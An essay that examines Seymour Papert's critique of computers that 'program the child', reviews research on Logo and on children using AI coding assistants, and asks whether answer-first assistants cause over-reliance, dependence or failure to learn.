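# Papert's critique of computers that "program the child", AI assistants that answer first, and whether asking questions first reduces over-reliance

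## What did Papert mean by the computer programming the child?

Seymour Papert (1928–2016) was a mathematician and educational theorist who spent most of his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). From the 1960s on he argued that children learn best when they build things, that computers give them much more to build with, and that schools were using computers the wrong way round, to put children through lessons. People can now apply his argument to AI assistants, which answer a typed question at once and usually in full. Many people worry that users will stop checking answers or lose the ability to work alone, and one proposed remedy is an assistant that asks the user something before it answers. Whether Papert's argument supports the worry or the remedy depends on what he was objecting to, which was a fairly particular kind of machine.

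Papert grew up in South Africa, earned a doctorate in mathematics in Johannesburg and began a second doctorate at Cambridge, according to *History of Logo* (2020), by Solomon, Harvey and colleagues. Near the end of his Cambridge work he moved to Paris, where he heard lectures by Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist of child development. Piaget liked having mathematicians around him and invited Papert to Geneva. Papert worked there from 1958 through 1963, then joined Marvin Minsky's artificial intelligence group at MIT in January 1964. Two years later he, Wallace Feurzeig, Daniel Bobrow and Cynthia Solomon (the history's first author) invented Logo, the first programming language designed for children.

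### Lessons by teletype

Patrick Suppes of Stanford University set out the case for computer-assisted instruction, also called computer-aided instruction, in the same year that Logo was invented. In *The Uses of Computers in Education*, he predicted that millions of schoolchildren would soon have a personal tutor, as Alexander the Great had in Aristotle. Unlike a textbook, which gives every child the same problems, a computer can store each child's record and use it to choose the next problem.

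The system Suppes had running was more modest. In an elementary school a few miles from Stanford, each of eight classrooms had a teletype, a kind of electric typewriter, connected by telephone line to the university's computer. Pupils took turns using it for five to ten minutes a day. After a pupil typed their name, the computer looked up the previous day's score and picked a set of exercises, usually 20, at one of five levels of difficulty. Scores above 80 percent moved the pupil up a level, and scores below 60 percent moved them down. One drill that Suppes printed, on least common multiples, allowed ten seconds for an answer. The machine printed TIME IS UP if the pupil typed nothing, or WRONG if the pupil typed a wrong number, and then repeated the question. After a second failure, it printed the correct answer and asked the question a third time, then went on to the next question whatever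 the pupil had typed.

In a six-day drill on the laws of arithmetic, pupils ended the week with more than 90 percent of their answers right and answered twice as fast as on the first day, though these figures compare them only with their own earlier results. The drill did not replace the teacher's explanations, since the teacher had already presented each concept in class. *The Teacher and Computer-assisted Instruction* describes more ambitious "tutorial" systems that took over the main work of explaining a concept. Not all of these systems were rigid. Suppes described a logic exercise for which a program should accept any valid route from the premises to the conclusion and check each step.

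In *Mindstorms*, Papert (1980) wrote of schools where "the computer is being used to program the child". The computer sets exercises at a suitable level, gives feedback and dispenses information. Papert thought this reflected confusion about who should be in charge. In the Logo classroom, he wrote, the relationship is reversed: "The child programs the computer."

The phrase is a jibe, but it has a fairly exact meaning. A program is a list of instructions with branches, and what a user types decides which branch the computer follows. In the teletype drill, the child's answer is that input, and someone else has already decided which question comes next, what counts as right and when the work is finished. When a child writes a program, the child makes those decisions. *CAI Problems and Prospects* (Feurzeig and Papert, 1969), a summary for a conference panel that Suppes led, likewise distinguishes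 artificial teaching, where the computer controls the interaction, from programming, where the student does. Feurzeig and Papert expected computers to make good artificial teachers once research on artificial intelligence had gone further, and they saw promise in mixed arrangements where a program monitors a student's work and diagnoses difficulties.

Papert (1970) took a sharper tone a year later in *Teaching Children Thinking*, where he complained of "machines for processing children" and of rote learning that treats children like pigeons in a psychologist's box. Neither complaint contradicts Suppes's figures. Papert could grant that the drill raised arithmetic scores and still object, because he thought school arithmetic was poor material and because he cared about how children come to see themselves as learners, which the scores did not measure.

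### Builders and their materials

Papert's alternative rested on a theory of learning he adapted from Piaget, in which children build their own intellectual structures. Before they start school, children learn to talk, navigate space and get their way with their parents, all without lessons. They also invent theories. Some children see sugar disappear in water and, convinced that matter does not vanish, come up with a rough version of atomism. Papert thought it would be criminal to teach them the truth at that point, because a child gains more from inventing a theory than it can lose by believing a false one for a while.

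Piaget tended to explain the late development of a concept by its complexity, whereas Papert looked at what materials the surrounding culture gave children to build it from. Shoes, socks, knives and forks come in pairs, so a small child has plenty of material for building a sense of number. But most children cannot systematically make every possible pairing of beads of several colours until the fifth or sixth grade. Papert suggested that this task is no harder in itself than what seven-year-olds manage, and that children simply meet very few systematic procedures. A child who programs could treat the task as one loop inside another, holding the first colour fixed while running through all the second colours, then moving on to the next first colour. Even the usual mistake, counting red-blue and blue-red as two pairs, would be familiar. Papert offered this as a conjecture, and testing whether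 programming has such effects was left to later experiments on Logo.

Papert's second addition was feeling, and his evidence was his own childhood. He loved cars before he was two and, some years later, gears, especially the differential, which lets a car's two driven wheels turn at different speeds on a bend. The engine sets the total amount of turning, and how the wheels share it depends on the road, so one wheel gains what the other loses. When Papert met equations such as 3x + 4y = 10 at school, he saw a differential. The total is fixed at 10, so if x rises, y must fall. For example, x = 2 and y = 1 is a solution, and if x then rises by 4, y must fall by 3. He recalled that by the time he had worked out how many teeth each gear needed to represent the 3 and the 4, the equation was "a comfortable friend".

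The gears in the young Papert's head were a representation, meaning a learner's own model for thinking about a subject, whether a picture, a procedure or an analogy. If a teacher had told him that y goes down when x goes up, he would have had a sentence to remember. With the gears, he could work through an equation he had never seen by imagining them turning, and he could feel the motion because he could imagine being the gear.

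Papert warned that giving every child a gear set would miss the point, since nobody had told him to learn about gears and another child might love something else. He hoped that the computer, which can simulate almost anything, would let each child find their own equivalent of the gears. He also remarked that testing him at age two would have shown no effect, because the benefit came many years later. This is a fair warning against short-term tests, but it also makes his claim very hard to refute, and the claim starts from one man's memory of his early childhood.

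The third addition gave the theory its name. Psychologists call the view that people build their own knowledge constructivism. Papert called his version constructionism. It adds that people build knowledge best while making something they care about and can show to others, "whether it's a sand castle on the beach or a theory of the universe" (Papert and Harel, 1991, *Situating Constructionism*). The idea went back to a junior high school in Lexington, Massachusetts, where Papert used to pass an art room on his way to a mathematics class. The art pupils were carving soap. They worked on one piece for weeks, had time to try ideas and drop them, and looked at one another's work. In mathematics, pupils solved a small problem or failed to, and moved on. Papert wanted a mathematics class more like the art room, and for a long time his only name for it was "soap-sculpture math".

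### Drawing a house

Logo already existed when Papert watched the soap carvers, but it had no graphics yet. The carvings helped inspire the Turtle, which became Logo's best-known feature. The Turtle is a small robot on the floor or a pointer on a screen. It has a position and a heading, and it draws a line as it moves. The command FORWARD 100 moves it 100 steps in the direction it faces, and RIGHT 90 turns it 90 degrees clockwise on the spot. A child can give a list of commands a name, such as SQUARE, and then use the name as a command.

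Suppose a child wants a house, with a square for the walls and an equilateral triangle for the roof. The square gives no trouble: go forward, turn right 90, and do this four times. Each corner of an equilateral triangle measures 60 degrees, so the natural first try is this:

```
TO TRIANGLE
  REPEAT 3
    FORWARD 100
    RIGHT 60
END
```

The Turtle draws three sides of a regular hexagon instead of a triangle. *Turtle Geometry* (1986), a textbook from MIT, uses this mistake to introduce its subject. The 60 degrees is the angle between two sides of the triangle, measured inside the corner. But the Turtle reaches the corner facing along the side it has just drawn, so to face along the next side it has to turn through the outside angle, which is 180 minus 60, or 120 degrees.

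The child can find this out without knowing any rule about angles by "playing Turtle", which means getting up and walking the figure. Someone who walks round a triangle and ends up where they started, facing the same way, has turned 360 degrees. Three equal turns must therefore be 120 degrees each. Three turns of 60 degrees add up to only 180 and leave the walker facing backwards. The problem did not show up with the square because 90 degrees is the only angle for which the inside and outside of a corner are equal.

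Papert described a second bug, which a girl called Pamela met when she combined her working programs for a square and a triangle. She told the Turtle to draw one and then the other, and the triangle came out inside the square. By walking the Turtle's track, she saw that both shapes began at the same corner, in the same direction, and turned right. So she made a triangle that turned left. That put the roof outside the walls but on the side of the house, and a quarter turn at the start of the program set the whole drawing upright. The textbook's fix instead moves the Turtle to the top of the wall and turns it 30 degrees, to match the slope of the roof, before drawing the triangle.

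Someone could have given the child a finished drawing of a house, or the finished program, and the screen would have looked the same. But after the two repairs, the child can think of corners as amounts of turning, and can use that idea to work out shapes nobody has mentioned. A pentagon needs turns of 72 degrees, because five of them make 360, and a hexagon needs turns of 60, so the failed triangle program was the first half of a correct hexagon program. The child also has a method for the next time a figure comes out wrong, and two named procedures to reuse in other drawings.

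Writing programs may also change children's attitude to failure. Papert (1970), in *Logo Book Draft*, wrote that a program that fails to do what its author intended still does something, and that the author can find out exactly why. He described children coming to see this in stages. At first they would test a program only on the case they had built it for. Later, a child whose program for spelling words backwards got eight words out of ten called it a success and gave it a grade of 80 percent. In the last stage, children became interested in the failures and asked why the program reversed CAT and LION correctly but left EAGLE as it was. Someone who is given a correct program has no reason to ask that. The example of the house doesn't show whether the habit carries over from Logo to anything else.

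### The most learning for the least teaching

In *Mindstorms*, Papert insisted that he did not mean leaving the child alone. Adults were to support children while they built. Some earlier sentences in the book can still be read as a case against teaching, because they predict that children will come to learn much of what schools teach "without organized instruction" and that schools as they then were had no place in the future.

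Papert was criticizing a doctrine about teaching that he called instructionism. In *Constructionism vs. Instructionism*, a video talk to Japanese educators in the 1980s, he defined it as the theory that better education must come from better instruction, so computers in the classroom should do the instructing. In *The Children's Machine*, Papert (1993) distinguished this doctrine from teaching itself, whose value he said it would be silly to question. The goal, he wrote, was "to produce the most learning for the least teaching". Reducing teaching without changing anything else would not achieve this, because the child also needs good tools and projects worth doing, and someone has to provide them.

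The talk shows how Papert thought lessons and projects fit together. Ebonique, a girl at a school in Boston, was near the bottom of her class in mathematics. She believed that if you shade half of a shape, the unshaded part is not a fraction. Her class spent some months writing programs to explain fractions to others, and she drew a house in which nearly every shape was a half, with a caption saying that all the parts were fractions, "not just the shaded ones". Afterwards she moved to the top mathematics group and stayed there. Papert stressed that she had been going to her ordinary lessons all along, and in his account the project made her able to listen to them. He was therefore counting on the lessons too, though a single case in which both ran together cannot show how much each contributed.

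Teachers also taught in the Logo classroom. Papert wrote that when a child asked how to make the Turtle draw a circle, the instructor would suggest walking in a circle and describing the steps, and would not supply the program. If the child got stuck after that, the instructor gave more help, mostly with the method.

Papert also didn't think that questions were inherently better than answers. In *Teaching Children to Be Mathematicians vs. Teaching About Mathematics*, Papert (1971) made fun of "discovery" lessons by imagining a poetry teacher with a perfected series of questions that leads the class to discover the line "Mary had a little lamb". The pupils reach the line without the teacher telling them anything, but they haven't written any poetry. By this standard, a machine that uses questions to lead a pupil to a fixed answer may be no closer to the Logo classroom than one that prints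 the answer.

### Over-reliance, dependence and failure to learn

Papert had some sympathy with Ivan Illich, a critic of schooling who argued that school mainly teaches people that they need to be taught, and so makes them dependent on it. Critics commonly accuse AI assistants of creating dependence too, but they often mean one of two other harms, and researchers need different evidence to detect each of the three.

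The child with the half-drawn triangle might ask an assistant for the program. If it gives her one with the 60-degree error and she accepts it without trying it out, she is over-relying on it. Over-reliance means accepting an output that is wrong, or accepting one without checking when checking was warranted. A researcher can observe over-reliance only while the assistant is in use, and the easiest way is to make sure some of its answers are wrong.

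If the assistant prints 120 and the child accepts it, the roof comes out right. The next day, without the assistant, she may be no better at working out the turns of a pentagon than she was before she asked. This is failure to learn, and it is measured by comparing her unaided performance before and after she used the assistant.

A child depends on the assistant if, without it, she now does worse or gives up sooner than she would have if she had never used it. Nobody can observe the same child both ways, so an experimenter needs a second group that worked without the assistant from the start. The last two harms often occur together, but either can occur alone. A child who would have walked out the triangle a month ago may now stop at the first wrong figure, yet still know everything about angles that she knew then. Another child may get a program for a problem she would otherwise never have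 tried, learn nothing from it, and be no worse off than before.

Papert's criticism of the computers of his day was about learning and dependence, and hardly about over-reliance in the sense of accepting wrong answers. Suppes's teletype printed the correct answer after two failures, so a pupil who copied it without thinking made no mistake in arithmetic.

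## Does his critique predict harm from an assistant that answers at once?

Papert died six years before ChatGPT appeared, so anyone who wants his verdict on AI assistants has to piece it together from what he wrote about other machines. Most assistants are by default answer-first, meaning that they give a complete answer at once, without asking what the user wants or has already tried. An argument against them in Papert's spirit might run as follows:

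1. Children come to understand a subject by building their own representations of it.
2. When a computer makes the decisions in a piece of work, the child builds less.
3. An answer-first assistant makes the decisions.
4. So a child who works with such an assistant will understand less than a child who does the work.
5. Children who regularly get answers from outside come to believe that answers have to come from outside.
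6. So a child who regularly works with such an assistant will become dependent on it.

Papert clearly believed the argument's assumption about building, and he took the idea about dependence from Illich, with reservations. The argument also assumes that the assistant makes the decisions. That assumption needs another source, and it is doubtful because an assistant that answers first is a different kind of machine from Suppes's teletype.

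### Who makes the decisions

The teletype program chose the next exercise, marked the answer and ended the session. An answer-first assistant responds only to requests, and the user chooses the subject, words the question, judges the reply and decides when to stop. The assistant therefore does not "program" its user in the sense that applied to the teletype.

But a piece of work involves decisions at several levels. Suppose the child who wants to draw a house asks an assistant for the program. She chose the house, but the assistant decides the rest: that a house is a square plus a triangle, that each shape gets its own named procedure, that the Turtle turns 120 degrees at the corners of the roof, and where it should stand before it starts on the roof. Making those decisions herself would have taught her about turning. So a weaker version of the assumption survives, in which the user still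 controls the task but the assistant takes over the method.

Often the user does not control the task either. If a teacher sets the house as homework and a pupil pastes the assignment into an assistant, the teacher has chosen the task, the assistant has supplied the method, and the pupil has copied text between them. Papert would probably have blamed the assignment as much as the assistant. He complained in *Mindstorms* that schools mostly used computers for "force-feeding indigestible material left over from the precomputer epoch".

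Mitchel Resnick, whose group at MIT developed Scratch, a programming environment in which children snap blocks of code together, also emphasized the task. In an opinion piece for The Hechinger Report, he discussed schemes that let students assemble "playlists" of learning modules and decide when and for how long to work on each one. He called this a step in the right direction but still too constraining, because students had no say in the activities themselves. An answer-first assistant does rather well by this standard, because it will help with almost any activity the user chooses.

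### What Papert wrote about machines that answer

The best support for a prediction of harm is Illich's claim, which Papert summarized in *The Children's Machine*, that school makes people dependent on it. Pupils who have always learned from lessons come to believe that learning requires lessons, so they don't try to learn without them. If assistants have the same effect, people who have always got answers by asking will come to believe that they can't work things out themselves, and will give up sooner when they have no assistant to ask.

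Papert recommended reading Illich to see an idea in its extreme form, but immediately added that everyone has experience that contradicts it. People who become really involved in something learn it, with or without school. If years of compulsory lessons don't stop people learning what they care about, that is some reason to think an optional assistant won't either. But Papert found his counterexamples in places that school doesn't reach. He admired cooks who measure two-thirds of one and a half cups with a spatula and a measuring cup, without multiplying fractions. People can use an assistant on their phones in the kitchen, so it could in principle affect the informal learning that school leaves alone.

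Papert also repeated a saying, which Piaget at least endorsed, that whenever adults teach a child something they take away a chance to discover it. One could say the same of every answer an assistant gives. But Papert read the saying only as a reminder to keep teaching in check. On that reading, an answer may still be worth giving even though it takes away a chance to discover something.

In a second-hand account of Papert's views, Levin, Semenov and Gorsky (2025, *Smart Learning in the 21st Century*) recall that he was critical of the Internet and worried that passively consuming information might undermine active learning. They worked with his ideas from the late 1980s, often with his direct involvement, and they present this as one of several of his positions that seem odd today.

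A passage about *Star Trek* supports the other side. The starship Enterprise has a computer that gives fast and accurate answers to complex questions, which made it about the closest example of an answer-first assistant available in 1980. Papert remarked that nothing in the series suggests that the crew think very differently from twentieth-century people. He called the crew's use of the computer instrumental. He was more interested in uses that would change people's thinking even when they had no computer at hand.

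In this passage, Papert complains that the Enterprise computer left the crew's minds as they were. He does not suggest that it made them worse or predict that they would become dependent on it. A captain who asks for a course and gets one is no worse at navigation than before, though he is worse than he would be if he had spent years plotting courses himself. He has missed a chance to learn, and whether that matters depends on what he did with the time.

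Papert even wrote approvingly of answers on demand. Children who got stuck in a video game could call Nintendo's hotlines or read strategy magazines, and get the sort of advice a teacher would give if the game were a school subject. Papert took this as evidence that children who really want to learn something will manage without professional teaching.

Papert comes closest to describing present-day assistants in a magazine article, *Obsolete Skill Set* (Papert, 1993). A four-year-old girl who had heard that he grew up in Africa asked him how giraffes sleep. He didn't know. At home he looked through one reference book after another, and he enjoyed the search so much that it seemed unfair to him that the girl, who couldn't read, could not do the same. He predicted a "Knowledge Machine" that would let a four-year-old move through a virtual space and see for herself how giraffes live. He thought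 such machines would force schools to change radically or collapse.

Papert compared the Knowledge Machine with asking an adult, which is what the girl had to do in 1993. He called that method highly unreliable and usually not very interactive. A conversational assistant matches the machine he hoped for in that it is much more interactive than a busy adult and a child can use it by speaking.

But Papert welcomed exploring, and his own exploration never turned up the answer. By bedtime he knew enough about giraffes to work out that they probably sleep standing up. He valued the "web of intuitive connections" that had formed along the way. An answer-first assistant would have ended the search in a sentence. Its answer would also have been more accurate than his conclusion, because giraffes doze on their feet but lie down for their deepest sleep. Whether the girl would have missed out on those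 connections depends on whether she went on to ask more questions, as four-year-olds usually do.

Papert was also willing to see some skills go. He wrote in *Mindstorms* that society had needed many people who could do long division quickly and accurately before electronic calculators, but that now calculators were cheap it should reconsider spending several hundred hours of every child's life on such skills. Some of his followers extend this attitude to AI. *Our Roots*, a page by Constructing Modern Knowledge, an organisation his colleague Gary Stager co-founded, describes AI as a prosthetic, under a line attributed to Papert: "Everyone needs a prosthetic!" Yet Papert also promised in *Mindstorms* to show how computers could, "without creating a dependence on machines", break the cycle in which parents pass on a fear of mathematics. The two positions are compatible if he was content for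 machines to take over a procedure as long as people could still think about the subject. In that case, becoming less able to do something unaided is a harm only if the skill was worth keeping.

### Three claims that experiments can test

These passages do not imply that answer-first assistants cause harm, but they support three narrower claims that experiments can test.

The most basic claim is that people learn less from an answer they are given than from one they work out themselves. To test it, an experimenter would have some people work out a set of problems and give others the answers, then test everybody without help. Under Papert's theory, the second group could still learn something. He agreed with Piaget that no one can hand over knowledge ready-made, and that people who hear an explanation reconstruct their own version of it. For example, a child who reads that the turn is 120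 degrees and wonders why it isn't 60 has started to build their own understanding of the answer.

Levin and colleagues make a serious argument against this claim, based on cognitive load theory, which starts from the fact that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. If an assistant gathers the information and gives the problem a basic structure, they argue, learners can spend their limited attention on deeper concepts. This seems right when the assistant takes over a distraction, such as the spelling of a command. In the house example, though, most of what there was to learn was how to split the drawing into a square and a triangle and fit them together. A supplied answer is therefore likely to do the most harm when it covers what the learner was supposed to learn.

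Another claim, from the Illich passage, is that people who are habitually supplied with something come to depend on it. A single session with an assistant would be a weak test of this, since the claim is about habit. A good test needs repeated use and, like any test of dependence, a comparison group. It should also record how soon people give up, because the mechanism is a loss of belief in one's own ability, which could reduce persistence before it lowers scores. Based on the calculator passage, the task should also be one that people still have reason to do for themselves.

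Papert's most distinctive claim is that the effect depends on whose purpose the work serves. Many psychologists who have never read him would accept the other two. In *Mindstorms*, he wrote that children who program acquire knowledge "for a recognizable personal purpose" and then do something with it. If a boy making his own game asks how to get a ball to bounce, he can put the answer straight into the game, see whether it works, and change it if he doesn't like it. If the same question is the fourth item on a worksheet, he has no further use for the answer once the item is finished. So the same assistant should do more harm on tasks that other people set than on tasks that users choose. An experiment to test this would need to vary both whether people have the assistant and whether they choose their own project. This is hard to do well, because people who choose their own projects do different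 things, and their results are hard to compare. Papert would have expected this difficulty, since he objected to asking what a device does by itself.

Papert made no claim about whether questions should come before answers, so citing him in favour of assistants that ask first extends his argument. His closest example is a Logo instructor who was asked for a circle program and offered a method instead, but Papert was interested in the method. A compulsory question would also steer the learner, which was his complaint about the teletype.

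### Does prompting count as programming?

At a 2023 panel, the education researcher Justin Reich suggested replacing "computer" with "AI" in Papert's phrase and asked whether AI will program kids or kids will program AI. Rismanchian and Doroudi take up his question in *Learning by Co-constructing with Stupid (but Useful) Generative AI*. The answer depends on what counts as programming. If typing a request is enough, everyone who uses an assistant is already programming it, and Papert would have little to object to.

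Papert defined programming broadly, as simply communicating with a computer in a language that both it and the user can "understand". He imagined an electronic sketchpad that would take instructions by typing, speech or pointing with a wand. English is now such a language, so writing a prompt counts as programming if his definition is read literally.

Papert valued programming because he thought that children who teach a computer to do something have to examine how they do it themselves. To program a circle, a child has to notice that walking in one means repeatedly taking a little step and turning a little. Someone who types "draw a circle" communicates with the computer without having to notice this. A prompt like "Make me a game" specifies almost nothing, but one that sets out the rules of a maze, what happens when the ghost touches the player and how the score is kept has much of the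 content of a program, even if the assistant writes the code.

Prompting also changes what happens when the user makes a mistake. Logo does exactly what it is programmed to do, so the child who turned the Turtle 60 degrees saw half a hexagon and could trace the fault to her own idea of how far to turn at a corner. Assistants fill in what the user probably meant. If one received her faulty program and was told she wanted a triangle, it might well change the 60 to 120. She would get her triangle but still believe that the Turtle turns through the inside angle.

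Rismanchian and Doroudi propose to bring debugging back by having children repair the AI's code. Their example is also a Turtle drawing. They gave GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could process images, a picture of an eight-pointed star and asked for the program. It produced a star with nine points, using a turn of 180 − 180/n degrees, where n is the number of points. The rule about total turning explains why changing the 9 to an 8 in the code does not fix it. With nine points, each turn is 160 degrees, so nine turns make 1,440 degrees, or four full rotations, and the Turtle ends up facing the way it started. With eight points, each turn is 157.5 degrees, so eight turns make 1,260 degrees, or three and a half rotations, and the Turtle ends up facing backwards, halfway through a sixteen-pointed star. A turn of 135 degrees works because eight of them make exactly three rotations. A child who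 finds this out by correcting the code has learned something about the geometry of stars.

But this depends on the machine being wrong. On a set of such drawing problems that Rismanchian and Doroudi built with colleagues, the best model at the time solved about 20 percent. By the time they wrote, OpenAI's o4-mini could already draw the eight-pointed star, though it failed on the next pattern they tried. Models have improved a lot since, and a lesson plan that relies on their mistakes will not last. Another of their examples may stay relevant longer. They asked ChatGPT for a program that draws a sheep and got one with the ears, legs and body in the wrong places, which one of them then edited into a better sheep. Even an assistant that made no geometric errors would not have the child's own idea of the sheep to work from, so the child would still have something to change.

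Levin thinks programming was never the essential part. Levin and colleagues see the need to write code as a limitation of Papert's computer as an "object to think with". In their view, generative AI removes that limitation and becomes a "partner to think with". *Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science* (Levin, 2026) goes further and describes an "agent" to think with. In this account, the learner navigates instead of programming. She sets off towards something she cannot fully specify, reads each reply and adjusts her direction. She contributes tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words, and the system contributes its enormous range.

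Levin contrasts this with Logo, writing that a Logo learner could form a complete plan before running anything. Some did, but Papert was fond of the ones who didn't. He quoted his colleague Sherry Turkle's account of a boy called Kevin, who was navigating even as he wrote programs. Kevin made a space scene by throwing shapes onto the screen until he had a red rocket he liked, and only then thought about how to make it move.

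A bigger difficulty is that navigation in Levin's sense requires knowledge the learner may not have. Levin expects a skilled navigator to notice when the system has begun to make things up, from an over-confident tone or a loss of consistency. An experienced physician could perhaps do this with a medical question, but a ten-year-old asking about fractions has little tacit knowledge to contribute and is unlikely to spot the error. Levin's argument is theoretical and includes no data on learners, so it is not evidence that navigating leaves people better able to think without the system.

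Resnick is more cautious. According to Rismanchian and Doroudi's summary of his 2024 essay, he argued that generative AI can serve either instructionism or constructionism, and he finds the second use more compelling because he thinks constructionism is generally the better approach to education. In *La inteligencia artificial generativa y el aprendizaje creativo*, Resnick (2025) makes the same point about technology in general, arguing that there are many ways to bring a new technology into learning and that different choices can have very different outcomes. He concludes that people should decide what kind of education they want and design the technology to fit. If he is right, we cannot predict harm from the technology alone. But his advice is for people who design tools and run schools, and it includes no prediction of how a pupil with an essay due the next morning will use an ordinary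 assistant.

### Children with a coding assistant

In *Scratch Copilot*, Druga and Ko (2025) watched 18 children from 11 countries use an AI assistant in a Scratch-like environment. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and appeared in a chat window beside the workspace. Each child met alone with a researcher by video for 40 to 50 minutes. The children first made something simple without the assistant, then used it on a project they had chosen, such as a maze game or an animated story, and finally talked about the experience.

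Druga and Ko instructed the assistant to reply in one short phrase, to try asking a question first so that the child could find the answer, and to give the answer if the child asked the same thing more than twice. They chose these instructions because children in an earlier study had said they wanted support that still encouraged them to find solutions on their own.

Most of the children readily took ideas from the assistant, and 13 of the 18 asked for them, but nine rejected at least one suggestion. A ten-year-old explained, "It's like a teammate who knows coding tricks, but I'm the captain." A seven-year-old boy often dragged the suggested blocks aside and tried them by hand before using them in his project. He also turned down bouncing code that worked, because he wanted his crab to flip upside down. Another child did a small piece of debugging when she was not satisfied with a picture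 of an elf and added "full body and no background" to her request.

This is how Papert would have expected children to behave when the work is their own. But it is weak evidence for his claim about purpose, because Druga and Ko had no group working on assigned tasks and none working without the assistant. They also did not test what the children could do afterwards. The researcher encouraged children to try the assistant when they got stuck, and stepped in on the roughly 30 percent of queries that it failed to answer. Some children at first seemed to assume that its suggestions were always correct, and a failure sometimes prompted them to troubleshoot.

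The assistant's replies also show that an instruction to ask first may not stop it from giving the answer. When a seven-year-old wanted an action to repeat, it asked, "Have you tried using a forever loop with a move block inside?" That question contains the complete answer. If the assistant had asked what the character should keep doing, the child would still have had to find the loop.

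## How well has Papert's account of learning held up?

A prediction of harm based on Papert's theory is only as reliable as the theory. Psychologists began to test it in the early 1980s, when schools were buying microcomputers and many used them to teach Logo. Most of the tests measured whether children who programmed became better at thinking about anything other than programs.

### Planning the classroom chores

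The best-known tests come from Bank Street College in New York, where Pea and Kurland (1984) studied planning in a paper titled *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills*. A programmer has to divide a task into parts and put them in order, and Feurzeig, one of Logo's inventors, had listed planning among the general skills that programming could be used to teach.

In the first year, two classes of 25 pupils at a Manhattan private school programmed in Logo. One class was aged eight and nine, the other eleven and twelve, and each had six computers. The teachers had trained in Logo and tried to follow *Mindstorms*. After some simple lessons in the first weeks, they let the children choose their own projects and mostly answered questions. The average child spent about 30 hours programming over the year.

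Pea and Kurland showed 32 children, half of them from the Logo classes, a map of an imaginary classroom and asked them to find the shortest route for one person to do six chores, such as watering the plants, washing the tables and pushing in the chairs. Finishing each chore before starting the next meant crossing the room many times. A good plan split up the chores and regrouped the parts by place, so that the person washed a table and pushed in its chairs on the same visit.

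The children took the test twice, four months apart, and the Logo pupils did not differ significantly from the others in their routes or in how they planned them. The younger Logo pupils did average higher than the younger comparison pupils on their last plans, 86 to 67 on a scale where 100 is the shortest route, but each of these groups had only eight children, so chance could easily produce a gap that size. The younger Logo pupils had also been ahead at the first session, by 70 to 47, and the comparison pupils gained slightly more between sessions. Those gains are hard to interpret too, because the Logo pupils had already been programming for about two months by the first session, and Pea and Kurland had picked the ones who had done a lot of it.

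A second study, with new pupils, made the test more like programming. Children called out commands such as WALK TO THE SHELF and PICK UP THE SPONGE for an imaginary one-armed robot. The computer rejected impossible commands and timed the finished plan, and half the children could watch the robot's path, move by move. If Logo teaches children to plan ahead and then debug, pupils who had programmed in it should have thought longer at the start, made more use of the feedback, and repaired their old plans instead of starting again. At the end of the year, the 32 pupils who had programmed did none of these things significantly more than the 32 who had not. The programmers' third plans took the robot about 1,160 seconds on average, compared with about 1,135 for the others and a best possible time of 900.

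Pea and Kurland thought Logo itself might be at fault, or that the children had spent too little time on it, but they mainly blamed discovery teaching. They wrote that "teachers are told not to teach" and that nobody tells them what to do instead. Their second study only partly fits this explanation. By then both teachers had become more directive and were giving group lessons, but the lessons were about programming, and nobody had tried teaching the children to plan. Weir (1989), a Logo researcher whose work Papert cited, also thought an activity would not connect with formal thinking by itself, and that someone taking part must have the academic goal of getting the others to understand the concepts behind it.

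### Where Logo did better

In *Effects of Computer Programming on Young Children's Cognition*, Clements and Gullo (1984) directly compared Papert's two uses of the computer. They randomly assigned 18 six-year-olds to 12 weeks of either programming or computer-assisted instruction. Afterwards, the programmers were better than the other group at describing directions and at noticing when they had not understood something. Their scores on tests of reflectiveness and divergent thinking (producing many different ideas) also rose, while the other group's did not change significantly. The two groups did not differ on measures of general cognitive development.

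This is encouraging for Papert, but Clements and Gullo gave many tests to a very small group of children, so some differences could be due to luck. Describing directions is also close to what children do when they program a Turtle. A larger experiment, *Metacomponential Development in a Logo Programming Environment*, randomly assigned 48 third graders to 26 weeks of Logo or to a control group. The Logo group did better on an interview test of how children manage their own problem-solving. The abstract attributes the gain partly to how explicit and complete the teaching was, and suggests that Logo may help children less with planning than with forming a detailed mental picture of a problem. That would fit the Bank Street results.

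David Klahr and Sharon Carver studied debugging, the habit Papert valued most, in *Cognitive Objectives in a LOGO Debugging Curriculum* (1988). Pupils on ordinary Logo courses had not picked up effective debugging by themselves, so Klahr and Carver worked out what a good debugger does and taught it. The pupils learned to describe how the result differed from what they wanted, think of bugs that could cause the difference, and work out where in the program such a bug would be before changing anything. They then got better at finding mistakes in written instructions that had nothing to do with computers. So the habit can carry over from Logo to other tasks, at least when someone teaches it.

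*The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2018) combined 539 results from 105 studies with about 9,000 participants. Learning to program raised scores on tests of other cognitive skills by an average of 0.47 standard deviations, which would put the average person who learned to program ahead of about 68 percent of the comparison group. The gains were larger for creative thinking and mathematics than for literacy or school achievement.

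The average effect combines two kinds of comparison with very different results. The effect on other skills was 0.64 when the control group got no alternative treatment, but only 0.15 when it got some other instruction or activity. An effect of 0.15 puts the average programmer ahead of only about 56 percent of the control group. This smaller figure matters more for Papert, because he was comparing programming with other things children could do with their time. In the studies with no alternative treatment, much of the benefit may come from extra teaching or from doing something new. The length of the course made no difference on average, which counts somewhat against the idea that the Bank Street pupils just needed more hours, although few of the studies lasted nearly as long as Papert wanted.

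Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez-Scherer called the evidence promising in *Some Evidence on the Cognitive Benefits of Learning to Code* (2021), but wrote that transfer doesn't happen automatically and that teachers have to train it explicitly. Pea and Kurland had guessed this in 1984.

### Papert's reply

By then the Bank Street results had reached the popular press. *Psychology Today* quoted one of the researchers saying that Logo "promises more than it has delivered". Papert (1987), in *Computer Criticism vs. Technocentric Thinking*, objected to the question the researchers were asking. He argued that people ask what "the computer" or "Logo" does to children, though they would never ask whether wood produces good houses, because they know that depends on the carpenter. He called this technocentrism, after Piaget's egocentrism, a young child's difficulty in understanding anything independently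 of itself. Technocentric thinking puts the machine at the centre instead of the self.

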